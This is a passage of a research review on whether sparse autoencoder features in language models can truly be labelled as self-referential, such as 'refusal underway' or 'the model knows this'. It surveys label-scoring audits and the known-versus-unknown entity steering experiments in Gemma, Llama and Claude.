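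In the same year, David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, and neither knows which of the two he is. No further description of the world would help them. Lewis concluded that to have a first-person belief is to ascribe a property to oneself, rather than to believe that a certain description of the world is true.

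A feature that is active whenever a text mentions Llama 3.1 8B may represent Llama, and may be running inside Llama, without marking Llama as the model doing the computation. Perry was in a similar position before he looked in his trolley and realized that he was the shopper he was looking for. A feature for first-person chatbot prose is even further from being about the model itself. A "self" label requires that information marked as "self" affect how this system handles its own task in a way that the same information about another chatbot doesn't. To test this, a researcher could tell the model either that it has no internet access or that another assistant has none, and see whether the feature helps determine which statement stops the model from offering to look something up.

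First-person content doesn't always need a "self" feature. Hunger needn't specify who is hungry, because it only ever guides the animal that has it. Shea says something similar about the feeling of reliability, which concerns whichever inference produced it. A "refusal underway" feature could likewise be about this model's refusal without any component that stands for the model. The label "self" is more demanding than the other two because it implies a component that stands for the system across many situations.

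It is also unclear which system a self-referential feature would represent. Candidates include the network, the current conversation and the assistant character that chat training teaches the network to play. Millikan suggests that people understand social roles through pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at the same time. A teacher's idea of "what teachers do", for example, both describes teachers and guides the teacher's own behaviour. A feature that helps produce sentences like "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions" might represent the assistant's role in this way. It would then guide the model's behaviour, but it could describe the network quite inaccurately.

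### The link to theories of consciousness

Self-referential labels interest consciousness researchers because, on some theories, consciousness depends on self-directed representation. On David Rosenthal's higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the subject has a separate thought that they are in that state. On Uriah Kriegel's same-order theory, a conscious state represents itself as well as whatever else it represents.

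A monitor that registered a refusal, and was distinct from the state that produced it, would have roughly the structure that Rosenthal's theory requires, although the theory also requires a first-person thought that *I* am in the state. An intention-like refusal feature would not fit Kriegel's theory, which requires a state that represents itself, because the feature directs and describes the coming refusal instead. Even a feature with exactly the right content would only be a candidate, because both theories concern mental states, and whether anything in a language model is a mental state is a separate question. Many philosophers also reject both theories.

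## Audits that score labels against activations and effects

Researchers have tested large numbers of feature labels, mostly by sampling features regardless of subject and checking whether each label fits. Few of the sampled labels are self-referential, so the results apply to labels in general. They are still relevant to a label like "refusal underway", which can be true only if the feature is active in the right cases. A label that fails an audit is probably wrong, but passing doesn't establish whether the feature represents something about the model itself or about the world.

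### How scoring works

To score a label, a researcher derives a prediction from it and compares the prediction with the feature.

| Method | Procedure | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A model reads the label and predicts the feature's strength on every token | Predicted and real strengths rise and fall together |
| Detection | A model picks the excerpts that should activate the feature | The label separates active from inactive excerpts |
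| Fuzzing | A model judges whether the marked tokens are the active ones | The label picks out the right tokens |
| Generation | A model writes new texts from the label | The new texts activate the feature |
| Intervention | Researchers amplify the feature while the model writes | The output contains more of the labelled concept |

Only intervention scoring looks at what the feature does. The other methods test what switches it on. One version of intervention scoring comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, a framework for evaluating labels. They call the score *faithfulness*:

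$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

$R_0$ is the share of continuations that contain the labelled concept when the feature is set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength the researchers try. If 10% of continuations are refusals with the feature at zero and 55% are at the best strength, the score is 0.5. A feature labelled "refusal underway" could get that score by triggering a refusal, by making the word "sorry" more likely, or by representing the request as dangerous.

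Simulation, the oldest of these methods, takes a lot of computing and tends to favour broad labels. Puri and colleagues ranked labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by simulation score and compared the top tenth with the whole sample. The top tenth did only slightly better on two of the study's other measures and worse on *purity*, which is high when a feature's strong activations all belong to the labelled concept.

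A low score is also hard to interpret. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* points out that scores based on labels don't separate the quality of the label from the skill of the scorer or the interpretability of the feature.

### Labels that fit too much

A label can score well without distinguishing its feature from others. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann reanalysed labels that experts had written by hand for 722 features of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The experts used 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with another feature. They gave the label "plural nouns" to 101 features across 18 layers.

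Picking one feature out of 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits of information. These labels supply 6.65 bits on average, which is 2.85 bits too few, so a reader still has to choose among about $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ features.

Detection can't reveal this problem because the scorer considers one feature at a time. Two features with the same label that are active on the same excerpts will get the same score. McCann proposes a *discrimination score* instead. The researcher finds features that are active on similar texts, then collects texts that activate one feature of a pair and not the other. The scorer picks which texts fit the label better, and guessing gives a score of 0.5. For "refusal underway", the similar features might include one for apologies and one for dangerous requests, so the score would measure how well the label distinguishes its feature from those.

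McCann did not measure how often machine-written labels collide. He expects them to do worse than the experts' labels, although machine labels are often longer, which should make exact repeats rarer. Some collisions are harmless, since a model may represent the same thing at several layers.

Ordinary detection is also lenient because the inactive excerpts usually have nothing to do with the label. Almost any label about refusing is enough to tell a refusal from a recipe. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) searched for close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones, and report that these are better at falsifying labels that are too broad. To test the label "refusal underway", one could use a shop's letter turning down a refund, or a scene in a novel where somebody declines a proposal. If the feature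 is active on those too, "polite refusals" would be a better label.

### Features that miss cases

The active excerpts used in detection come from texts that already activated the feature, so detection doesn't measure how often the feature stays inactive on similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating excerpts for each feature and had it write ten similar texts, without showing it any label. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of these new texts that activate it.

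Most of the features tested in Gemma 2 2B did well. But of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the generated texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. The quality of the generated texts doesn't seem to explain these failures. Human judges rated 79% of 62 texts that had failed to activate their features as indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of texts that had activated them. The tests left out about four-fifths of the 10,000 features originally sampled, including those that were rarely active, so the failure rate among all features could be quite different.

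One known cause of low sensitivity is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one is on. For example, a mathematics feature might be inactive on algebra because the SAE also has an algebra feature and the sparsity penalty is lower when only one of them is active. A refusal feature could likewise be inactive when the model refuses medical questions, and an auditor would then be wrong to infer that the model was going to answer. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider.

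*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested labels across languages and scripts. Serbian uses both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other, so a researcher can change the script without changing the words. Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. He selected features whose labels described content and that were active on both the English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, then checked how often they were inactive on other versions of the sentence.

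| Version of the sentence | Misses at layer 16 | Misses at layer 53 |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 20.8% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 34.6% |

The selection favours English and Russian, so the gap between those languages and Serbian is probably exaggerated. But it doesn't favour either Serbian script, and the gap between the scripts grows with depth. On average, 73% of the features that are active on a Serbian sentence in either script are active in both, but a reader can't tell from a label where its feature stops working. One feature labelled "political leaders" missed a sentence about a leader only when the sentence was in Cyrillic.

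The same design could test the label "refusal underway". If a model refuses a request in both scripts, a feature that tracks the refusal should be active both times. If the feature is active only for the Latin version, it depends at least partly on the form of the text.

### How a good detector can usually be wrong

Suppose a feature is active on 95% of a model's refusals and on 2% of other text, and refusals make up 1% of all text. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 are refusals, and the feature is active on 95 of them. It is also active on 198 of the other 9,900. The chance that an active feature indicates a refusal is

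$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} \approx 0.32.$$

So a person who reads "refusal underway" whenever the feature is active will be right about one time in three.

A researcher who tested the same feature on 100 refusals and 100 other texts would find it active on 95 of the refusals and 2 of the others, and might conclude that when it is active, the text is a refusal 98% of the time. That figure is so high because refusals are far more common in the test than in ordinary text. For it to reach even 90% on ordinary text, the feature could be active on only about 0.1% of texts that aren't refusals.

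Detection would expose the problem if the active excerpts were a representative sample. A scorer that recognised every refusal would accept only a third of the active excerpts and reject nearly all the inactive ones, for a score of about 0.66. But if the researcher drew the active excerpts from the feature's strongest activations, and refusals were concentrated there, the score could be close to 1.

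### The "reasoning" features

The closest thing to a bulk test of self-referential labels is a study of "reasoning" features. Several groups had compared step-by-step reasoning with other text, picked the features that differed most, and interpreted them as part of the model's reasoning process. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to disprove this interpretation in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, using the top 100 such features from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

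They first inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, 45 to 90% of the features became significantly more active, though some of these effects were small. In the 14 combinations for which they give a full breakdown, the effect was large for 23 to 66 of the 100 features.

For features that didn't respond to inserted words, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern that might explain each one and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text without reasoning that raised the feature's activation above 50% of its maximum, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the chatty style of a reasoning trace. The second was paraphrased reasoning that brought the activation below 5% of its maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

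Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might capture verbal cues rather than the process behind them. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", which lies along a single direction in the activations, while the reasoning itself varies from case to case across many directions. If the feature directions are at right angles, the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. Suppose the cue and the reasoning both have size 3, but the reasoning is spread over 900 directions, or about 0.1 in each. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue shrinks only to 2.75, but about 99% of the reasoning coordinates become zero. The same argument would apply to refusals, which have cues such as "sorry" and "I can't". Real SAEs may behave differently from this simplified model.

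The criteria were strict. A feature that responded partly to reasoning and partly to a stock phrase would fail, and the tests would miss information about reasoning that was spread over many features. But the tests used existing text, so a feature only had to track reasoning in that text. The features did not meet this requirement, which is weaker than the claim that "the model is reasoning."

### Bad labels and bad features

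A label may fail because of the labeller or because of the feature. Puri and colleagues try to tell which by comparing several scores. Besides faithfulness and purity, they measure *clarity* by having a model write texts from the label and checking whether these activate the feature more than random text does. They also measure *responsiveness* by checking whether natural texts containing the concept activate the feature more than other texts do.

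One feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was just "belt". Texts written from the label didn't reliably activate the feature, so clarity was low. Responsiveness and purity were still high, because the label was close to the real pattern. A better label would fix the low clarity. Low purity is more serious, since it can mean the feature responds to several unrelated things.

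*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a more extreme case of a misleading label. Neuronpedia had described a feature as responding to third-person singular verbs, but texts written from that description did not activate it. The feature actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Neuronpedia's labels on 1,000 features of Gemma 2 2B had an average clarity of 0.43 with an SAE of about 16,000 features and 0.29 with one of about 65,000. A clarity of 0.43 means that a text written from the label activates the feature more than a random text does in roughly 72% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to put into words.

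Kim and colleagues have people sort features into five categories with the help of a classifier. Two categories cover faults in the SAE. In *incoherent splitting*, two features divide one concept with no sensible boundary between them, and in *noisy activation*, a feature is active on texts with nothing in common. Two more cover faults in the labeller, which may have missed a piece of spelling or a context that the texts share. The fifth category is for features that are well explained.

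Neither scheme has a category for a label that picks out the right texts but is wrong about what the feature represents. A self-referential label on a feature for chatbot prose would be an example.

### Truth and prediction

Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a small project for the SPAR research programme, inspected 50 labels that EleutherAI's pipeline had written for features of Gemma 2 2B, and judged 19 to be failures. Seven didn't properly capture the feature's range, and another seven described the input although the feature seemed to be about the upcoming output. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

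They then compared three sources of labels on 27 features: the pipeline, an AI agent that could run its own tests, and human interpretability researchers who could try out prompts and steer the model.

| Source of labels | Detection | Average of three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 67.6% |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| EleutherAI's pipeline | 85.1% | 83.8% |

The project's summary reports 58% for the experts and 82% and 84% for the two automated methods, but the experts' figure is a detection score while the other two are averages. The experts did worst on either measure.

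The expert labels may nevertheless have been more accurate. For one feature, the automated label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert label also covered "thus far" and "to date", but scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think that qualifications like these, which cover a feature's weaker activations, make a label harder for the scorer to apply. The sample is small, though, and Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automated labels and scored the labels, so it may have applied labels in its own style more easily.

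Another of the 27 features is more like "refusal underway". The expert concluded that it anticipates a next word related to applications, and this label scored 55%. The pipeline's label, which described the input, scored 85.5%. A label about what the model is preparing to do is hard to apply when the scorer sees only excerpts, even if the label is true. Scoring can therefore pass a false self-referential label that happens to match the right texts, or fail a true one that is hard to apply.

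Automated labels scored close to chance in an informal experiment on 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. A model wrote each label from the feature's top five excerpts, and a scorer applied it to the next ten. In a separate comparison of meanings, about 40% of the labels were closer to texts that left the feature inactive than to texts that activated it. Forty features are too few to establish a general rate, and the test may have been faulty. But the result fits Parkhamchuk and Payne's observation that a feature's weaker activations often look quite different from its strongest ones.

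### What switches a feature on and what it does

In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed that a high-scoring label for a neuron doesn't necessarily predict what happens when researchers intervene on it, as McCann recounts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later tried to close this gap by including a feature's effects on the output in the evidence for its label. According to Puri and colleagues, they found that combining both kinds of evidence gave more accurate labels. Puri and colleagues made a similar comparison themselves:

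| Basis of the label | Clarity | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts (Neuronpedia) | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Activating texts (their own prompt) | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Tokens the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

Labels based on promoted tokens were the best at predicting the effects of steering and the worst at predicting which texts activate the feature. Better prompting improved clarity and purity but did not change faithfulness. All the faithfulness scores are low, and Puri and colleagues didn't check whether the steered text still made sense.

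The gap also affects which features researchers choose. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites Arad and colleagues as evidence that searching by activations may miss features that have the desired effect on the output. It adds that the effect of steering can vary with the prompt and is sometimes the opposite of what the researcher intended. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), which compares outputs across a range of steering strengths, treats it as established that labels drawn from activations can fail a causal test.

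Liu and Deng used each model's weights to estimate how many features have an easily described effect on the output. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features pointed at a coherent group of output tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none did in the early layers and more than half did in the last layer. These shares depend on cutoffs the researchers chose partly by inspection.

Other features mainly redirect attention. Liu and Deng used the weights to find features that should strongly affect the next layer's attention, and then ablated them. This changed attention more than a matched control did in 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Such a feature might contribute to a refusal by making later tokens attend to a dangerous phrase in the request, but its label might mention only the phrase.

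Ablation results also depend on the SAE. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features tied to a single word, because the meaning of such a feature is rarely disputed. They ran 208 tests, each on one layer of one model with one SAE. In 178 of them, ablating these features lowered their words' scores significantly more than ablating matched controls did.

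On Gemma 3 1B, however, the effect was significant at only 9 of 26 layers with SAEs from Google's GemmaScope collection, compared with 18 of 25 layers with SAEs of another type. Cho and colleagues also found that the word roughly kept its rank among the model's candidate next words after the ablation for 91% of the GemmaScope features and 68% of the others. When a word keeps its rank, other features have probably made up for the missing one.

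If causal roles vary this much for single words, they could easily vary for refusal too. A researcher who finds that ablating a feature labeled "refusal underway" has no effect would need to try another SAE, or ablate related features together, before concluding that the model doesn't use that information.

### Untrained networks and repeated training

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. McCann reports that their interpretability scores were about the same as those of SAEs trained on trained transformers. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) likewise found that random baselines matched trained SAEs on these scores.

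A random, untrained network still turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find features for particular words, and a label such as "the word 'sorry'" can be accurate. But the network has learned no facts and has no policy of refusing anything, so a label such as "refusal underway" or "the model knows this" would be false however well it scored.

As a control, researchers could run the same labelling pipeline on a trained model and an untrained copy, and count the self-referential labels in each. If such labels were about as common for the untrained copy, they would mostly reflect the labeller's habits and the text of the excerpts.

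McCann cites Paulo and Belrose (2025) and Leask and colleagues (2025) as showing that nominally identical training procedures produce SAEs with different features. A "self" feature in one SAE may therefore have no close match in another. Finding similar features in several independently trained SAEs would make an accident of one training run a less likely explanation, but it wouldn't favour the self-directed reading, because a feature for first-person chatbot prose would probably recur too.

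## Contrast experiments on known and unknown entities

More experiments support the label "the model knows this" than support most other self-referential labels. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features in Google's Gemma 2 models that are active on names the model can recall facts about, and others that are active on names it can't. They started from this contrast and named the features after it, so the labels are the researchers' interpretation. But names in the first group also tend to be famous and common in the model's training data, and a feature could track either of those instead.

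### Sorting entities by what the model recalls

Ferrando and colleagues took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, along with attributes such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They had Gemma 2 fill in the attributes. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. Sorting entities by the model's recall rather than by fame is a strength of the design. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that the method misclassifies some entities, because a model can guess an attribute correctly, or recognize a film without recalling the details they asked about.

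They then read every SAE feature at the last token of each name. If $p_j(K)$ is the share of known entities on which feature $j$ is active, and $p_j(U)$ is the share of unknown ones, the separation score for a "known" feature is

$$s_j = p_j(K) - p_j(U),$$

and the score for an "unknown" feature is the same with the terms swapped. A feature active on 85% of known names and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.80. To find general features, the researchers computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked features by the lowest of the four. A feature that scored 0.9 on three types and 0.2 on cities would lose to one that scored 0.5 on everything. In Gemma 2 2B the scores rise through the early layers, peak near layer 9 of 26, and then level off.

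The top "known" feature in this model is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine". The top "unknown" feature is active on "Michael Joordan", "Turquoise Submarine" and a film called "20 Angry Men".

As a further check, Ferrando and colleagues used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

| Share of the new songs | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
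| "Known" feature active | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| "Unknown" feature active | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models. It is also weak evidence against the simplest fame reading, since some of these songs may have become hits after the models' training data was collected. But in Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the songs activated neither feature, so an inactive "unknown" feature is poor evidence that a song is known to the model. Some activations of the "known" feature may come from new songs that share a title with something older.

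### Steering towards refusal

Chat models sometimes decline a question because they lack the information rather than on safety grounds. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities and counted how often it declined, first without steering and then while steering with each feature. As a control, they steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

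Steering with the "unknown" feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of entity. Steering with the "known" feature lowered them only slightly. When the researchers edited the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally uses this direction.

The steering strengths were large, about twice the length of the residual stream vector. One sample question was about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player Gemma 2 2B doesn't know. Without steering, the model answered Berlin, and at strengths of 200 to 400 it declined to answer. At 500, still inside the range the researchers used, it called him a professional soccer player, and by 800 it had changed his surname to Barnhart.

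Steering with the "known" feature had little effect in Gemma 2 2B, possibly because the model didn't refuse very often to begin with. In Llama 3.1 8B, it didn't reduce refusals even though the model already refused most questions about unknown entities. If the two features were opposite ends of one scale that determined whether the model answers, steering with either one should change how often it refuses. The causal evidence is therefore better for "the model doesn't know this" than for "the model knows this".

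The SAEs came from the base model, before chat training, and the "unknown" feature already separated known from unknown names there. Chat training seems to have adapted this existing signal for refusal, so it would be too simple to call the feature a command to refuse.

### Effects on the retrieval of facts

Ferrando and colleagues also studied how the features affect recall. In Gemma 2, early attention heads (the separate units of the attention mechanism) gather the information in a name into its last token, and later heads retrieve facts from that token. For example, one head in layer 18 promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, two of his teams.

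These later heads pay more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, and steering with the "known" feature increased it. The researchers compared the top features with ten random ones. The "known" feature raised attention significantly more than the random feature in 10 of 10 comparisons for each Gemma model and in 7 of 10 for Llama. The "unknown" feature lowered it significantly in 9 of 10 for Gemma 2 2B and 10 of 10 for Llama, but in only 1 of 10 for Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best feature did much better.

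This is the best evidence for interpreting the features as self-directed. They act before the later heads fetch anything, so they can't record whether the fetching worked. They could indicate that earlier layers have already attached facts to the name, or estimate whether a search is worthwhile. Either would concern the model's own processing, but such an estimate needn't represent knowledge itself, just as a monkey's choice to skip a hard trial needn't.

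Another experiment tested whether the model uses the features when asked directly about its knowledge. The prompt was "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", with various names. Steering moved the answers in the expected direction, but the "known" feature had a small effect, and the unsteered model already leaned towards "yes" for unknown entities. If the features do monitor the model's knowledge, the model makes little use of them in answering this question.

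Ferrando and colleagues then searched chat models for features that predict a wrong answer before the model gives it. The best one in the first-generation Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that it ranked the wrong answer as more likely to be wrong in 73% of random pairs of one wrong and one right answer (guessing gives 50%). They called it an "unknown" feature. The web texts that activate it most are about a fire whose cause "remains under investigation", a patient whose condition the police did not disclose, and a game whose platforms had not yet been announced. In those texts, the missing information is unavailable to everyone, or at least to the reporter. The model may reuse a general signal for missing information when it can't recall an answer, but the feature could also just respond to questions that sound as though they have no public answer.

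### "Shows" and "suggests"

The paper's abstract exists in several versions, which differ in how strongly they claim that the features show self-knowledge. In the 2025 proceedings of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Ferrando and colleagues wrote that the result "shows that models can have self-knowledge: internal representations about their own capabilities". The version in the paper's full text has "suggests that models might have self-knowledge", and the preprint's online listing has the intermediate wording "suggests that models can".

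The experiments show that the features separate the two groups of names and affect both refusal and recall. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that the features are about the model's capabilities. The researchers are more careful inside the paper, where they note that this kind of knowledge awareness may be specific to recalling facts and needn't imply any other self-knowledge.

### A default refusal in Claude

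In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a related mechanism in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from a cross-layer transcoder rather than an SAE. As Anthropic explains in *Circuit Tracing*, a transcoder is a more interpretable component that replaces parts of the model, so its features describe steps of a computation rather than a stored activation.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it had no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features caused the apology. Features that mark any exchange between a user and the assistant activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" and "known entity" features suppress the group, and Claude answers "Basketball".

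The interventions mostly fit this account. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they turned them down for Jordan, Claude sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". But turning up the "unknown name" features did not make Claude decline the Jordan question. This is roughly the reverse of the result in Gemma, where the "unknown" feature had the stronger effect. The researchers also needed strengths well above the features' natural values, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

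One mistake by Claude is especially useful for interpreting the label. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly than for that question. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to name one. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Claude declined without any intervention, and none of the "known answer" features were active.

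The name Karpathy seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, although Claude did not produce a correct title. This is a real case of the ambiguity in the Mirela Dobrin example. Either the features represented knowledge and were wrong, or they correctly represented familiarity and Claude relied on them too much.

### Replication on a larger model

*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) repeated the search on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason step by step. The best single feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814. A simple probe on the residual stream reached 0.887, a difference that was not statistically significant. Researchers can inspect the feature, but it isn't a better detector than the probe.

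Steering with this feature did not make the model better calibrated, that is, better at declining questions it couldn't answer and answering those it could. Vicentino then ablated the top 200 features, about 0.3% of the dictionary. The effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating random features, but the ablation made the model invent more answers. For known entities, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of right answers fell from 8% to zero.

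A matched control can show that an intervention had a specific effect without showing that the label describes that effect. The label is also questionable if, at baseline, a model correctly answers only 8% of questions about "known" entities. The contrast then looks more like one between famous and obscure entities than one between entities the model knows and entities it doesn't.

Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, separately found directions tied to invented facts about unknown entities, and steered models with them. Together, these studies are strong evidence that models carry a signal of this general sort, but a model may not act on it. *Abstention geometry*, an informal study of Llama 3.1 8B posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the model represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline.

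### Fame and familiarity

Sorting entities by whether a model recalls facts about them does not remove the influence of fame. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 8B on facts from Wikidata and grouped the subjects by Wikipedia page views. The model answered correctly about 5% of the time for the least-viewed group and 52% for the most-viewed. Any feature that tracks fame would therefore score well at separating known from unknown entities.

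The obvious remedy is to match entities for page views and compare those the model can answer questions about with those it can't. Llama got nearly half of the questions wrong even for the most-viewed subjects, so there are plenty of entities to compare. Ferrando and colleagues report no such comparison.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, came at the problem from the other side, with four sizes of a Polish language model. For each of four categories he wrote questions about 42 famous entities, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. He used no SAE. Instead he measured how concentrated the activity was among the neurons of a layer, just before the model began its answer. One of his two measures is

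$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_k a_k^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. It equals 1 if a single neuron is active and $1/n$ if $n$ neurons are equally active. He also checked the models' answers about the famous athletes, sampling five answers for each.

| Model size | AUROC, famous against obscure real athletes | All five answers right, strict marking | All five right, lenient marking |
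|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.989 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.994 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 1.000 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.971 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The familiarity signal was nearly perfect in the smallest model, which never passed strict marking, and it didn't improve as the models got better at answering. Predicting which of the famous athletes a model would get right was much harder. With lenient marking, a probe reached 0.93 in the largest model, but in two of the others it did worse than a probe given shuffled labels.

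The zero understates the smallest model's knowledge, because small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added a title that he or she had never won. The signal supports the claim that a model recognizes a person, but not that it can answer questions about that person. The models also hardly used the signal to withhold or qualify answers. Across 2,520 answers, most of them about obscure or invented athletes, they declined twice and hedged once.

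Internal signals may track whether the model is *recalling* something, a useful middle position between familiarity and knowledge. Cheang and colleagues divided Llama's wrong answers into two kinds by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. If it changed a lot, the answer had come from something the model associates with that subject. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is an error of this kind, since Obama's name and Chicago often occur together. If the prediction barely changed, the model was guessing, relying little on the name.

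Existing detectors identified the guesses well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 on the errors by association, because the model's internal activity during these errors is almost the same as during correct recall. Training the model to decline had a similar limit, working on 82% of the guesses but only 33% of the errors by association. A feature that marked recall would be self-directed in a fairly strong sense, since recall is something the model does. But it would also be active when the model gives a false birthplace for Obama, so the label "the model knows this" would mislead users.

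### Odd spelling and unlikely words

"Michael Joordan" is a poor test because the extra letter makes him unknown and also breaks his name into unusual tokens. The feature could be responding to the misspelling.

Misspelling can't account for everything Ferrando and colleagues found. The unknown entities in their main dataset are real ones from Wikidata, and "20 Angry Men" contains only ordinary words. Brzezinka's comparison of famous and obscure real athletes also avoids invented spellings, and the signal was as strong as with invented names. He also found a smaller effect that spelling could explain. The models' activations separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.82, although the models presumably had almost no information about either group. Nobody has reported a comparable test of the SAE features, for example with names that differ in spelling but are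 equally unknown.

Ferrando and colleagues did test a related explanation, that the features only track how predictable a token is. The last word of a film title, for example, is easier to predict when the film is famous. On general web text, they found a correlation of only 0.067 between the strength of the "known" feature in Gemma 2 2B and the probability of the current token, and a correlation of zero for the "unknown" feature.

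The first of these numbers is less reassuring than it looks. The "known" feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that rare can't correlate strongly with anything common. If we treat it as simply on or off, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{on}} - \mu_{\text{off}}}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)},$$

where $q$ is the share of tokens on which it is on, $\mu_{\text{on}}$ and $\mu_{\text{off}}$ are the average token probabilities in the two cases, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With $q = 0.006$, the square root is about 0.077, so a correlation of 0.067 corresponds to a gap of nearly 0.9 standard deviations. The tokens that activate the feature could be considerably more predictable than average. In Llama the same calculation gives a gap close to zero, so predictability is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Comparing known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally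 predictable would be a better test.

### Question difficulty and other models

Some questions are hard for every model, so a feature that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly might only reflect how hard the question is. If so, another model's activations should predict Gemma's success just as well.

*Looking Inward* (2024) builds this idea into its definition of introspection, under which a model knows a fact about itself by introspection only if a stronger second model, given the first model's training data, would not report the same fact. A feature that reflected only how often a name occurs in the training data would fail this test, because anyone with the data could count the occurrences. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) makes the comparison stricter by using models with almost identical knowledge, since a model might predict itself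 better merely because the other model is very different.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) applied the cross-model test to internal activations. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations on the question or another model's. The main models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Over all questions, the other models' activations usually predicted correctness as well as the model's own.

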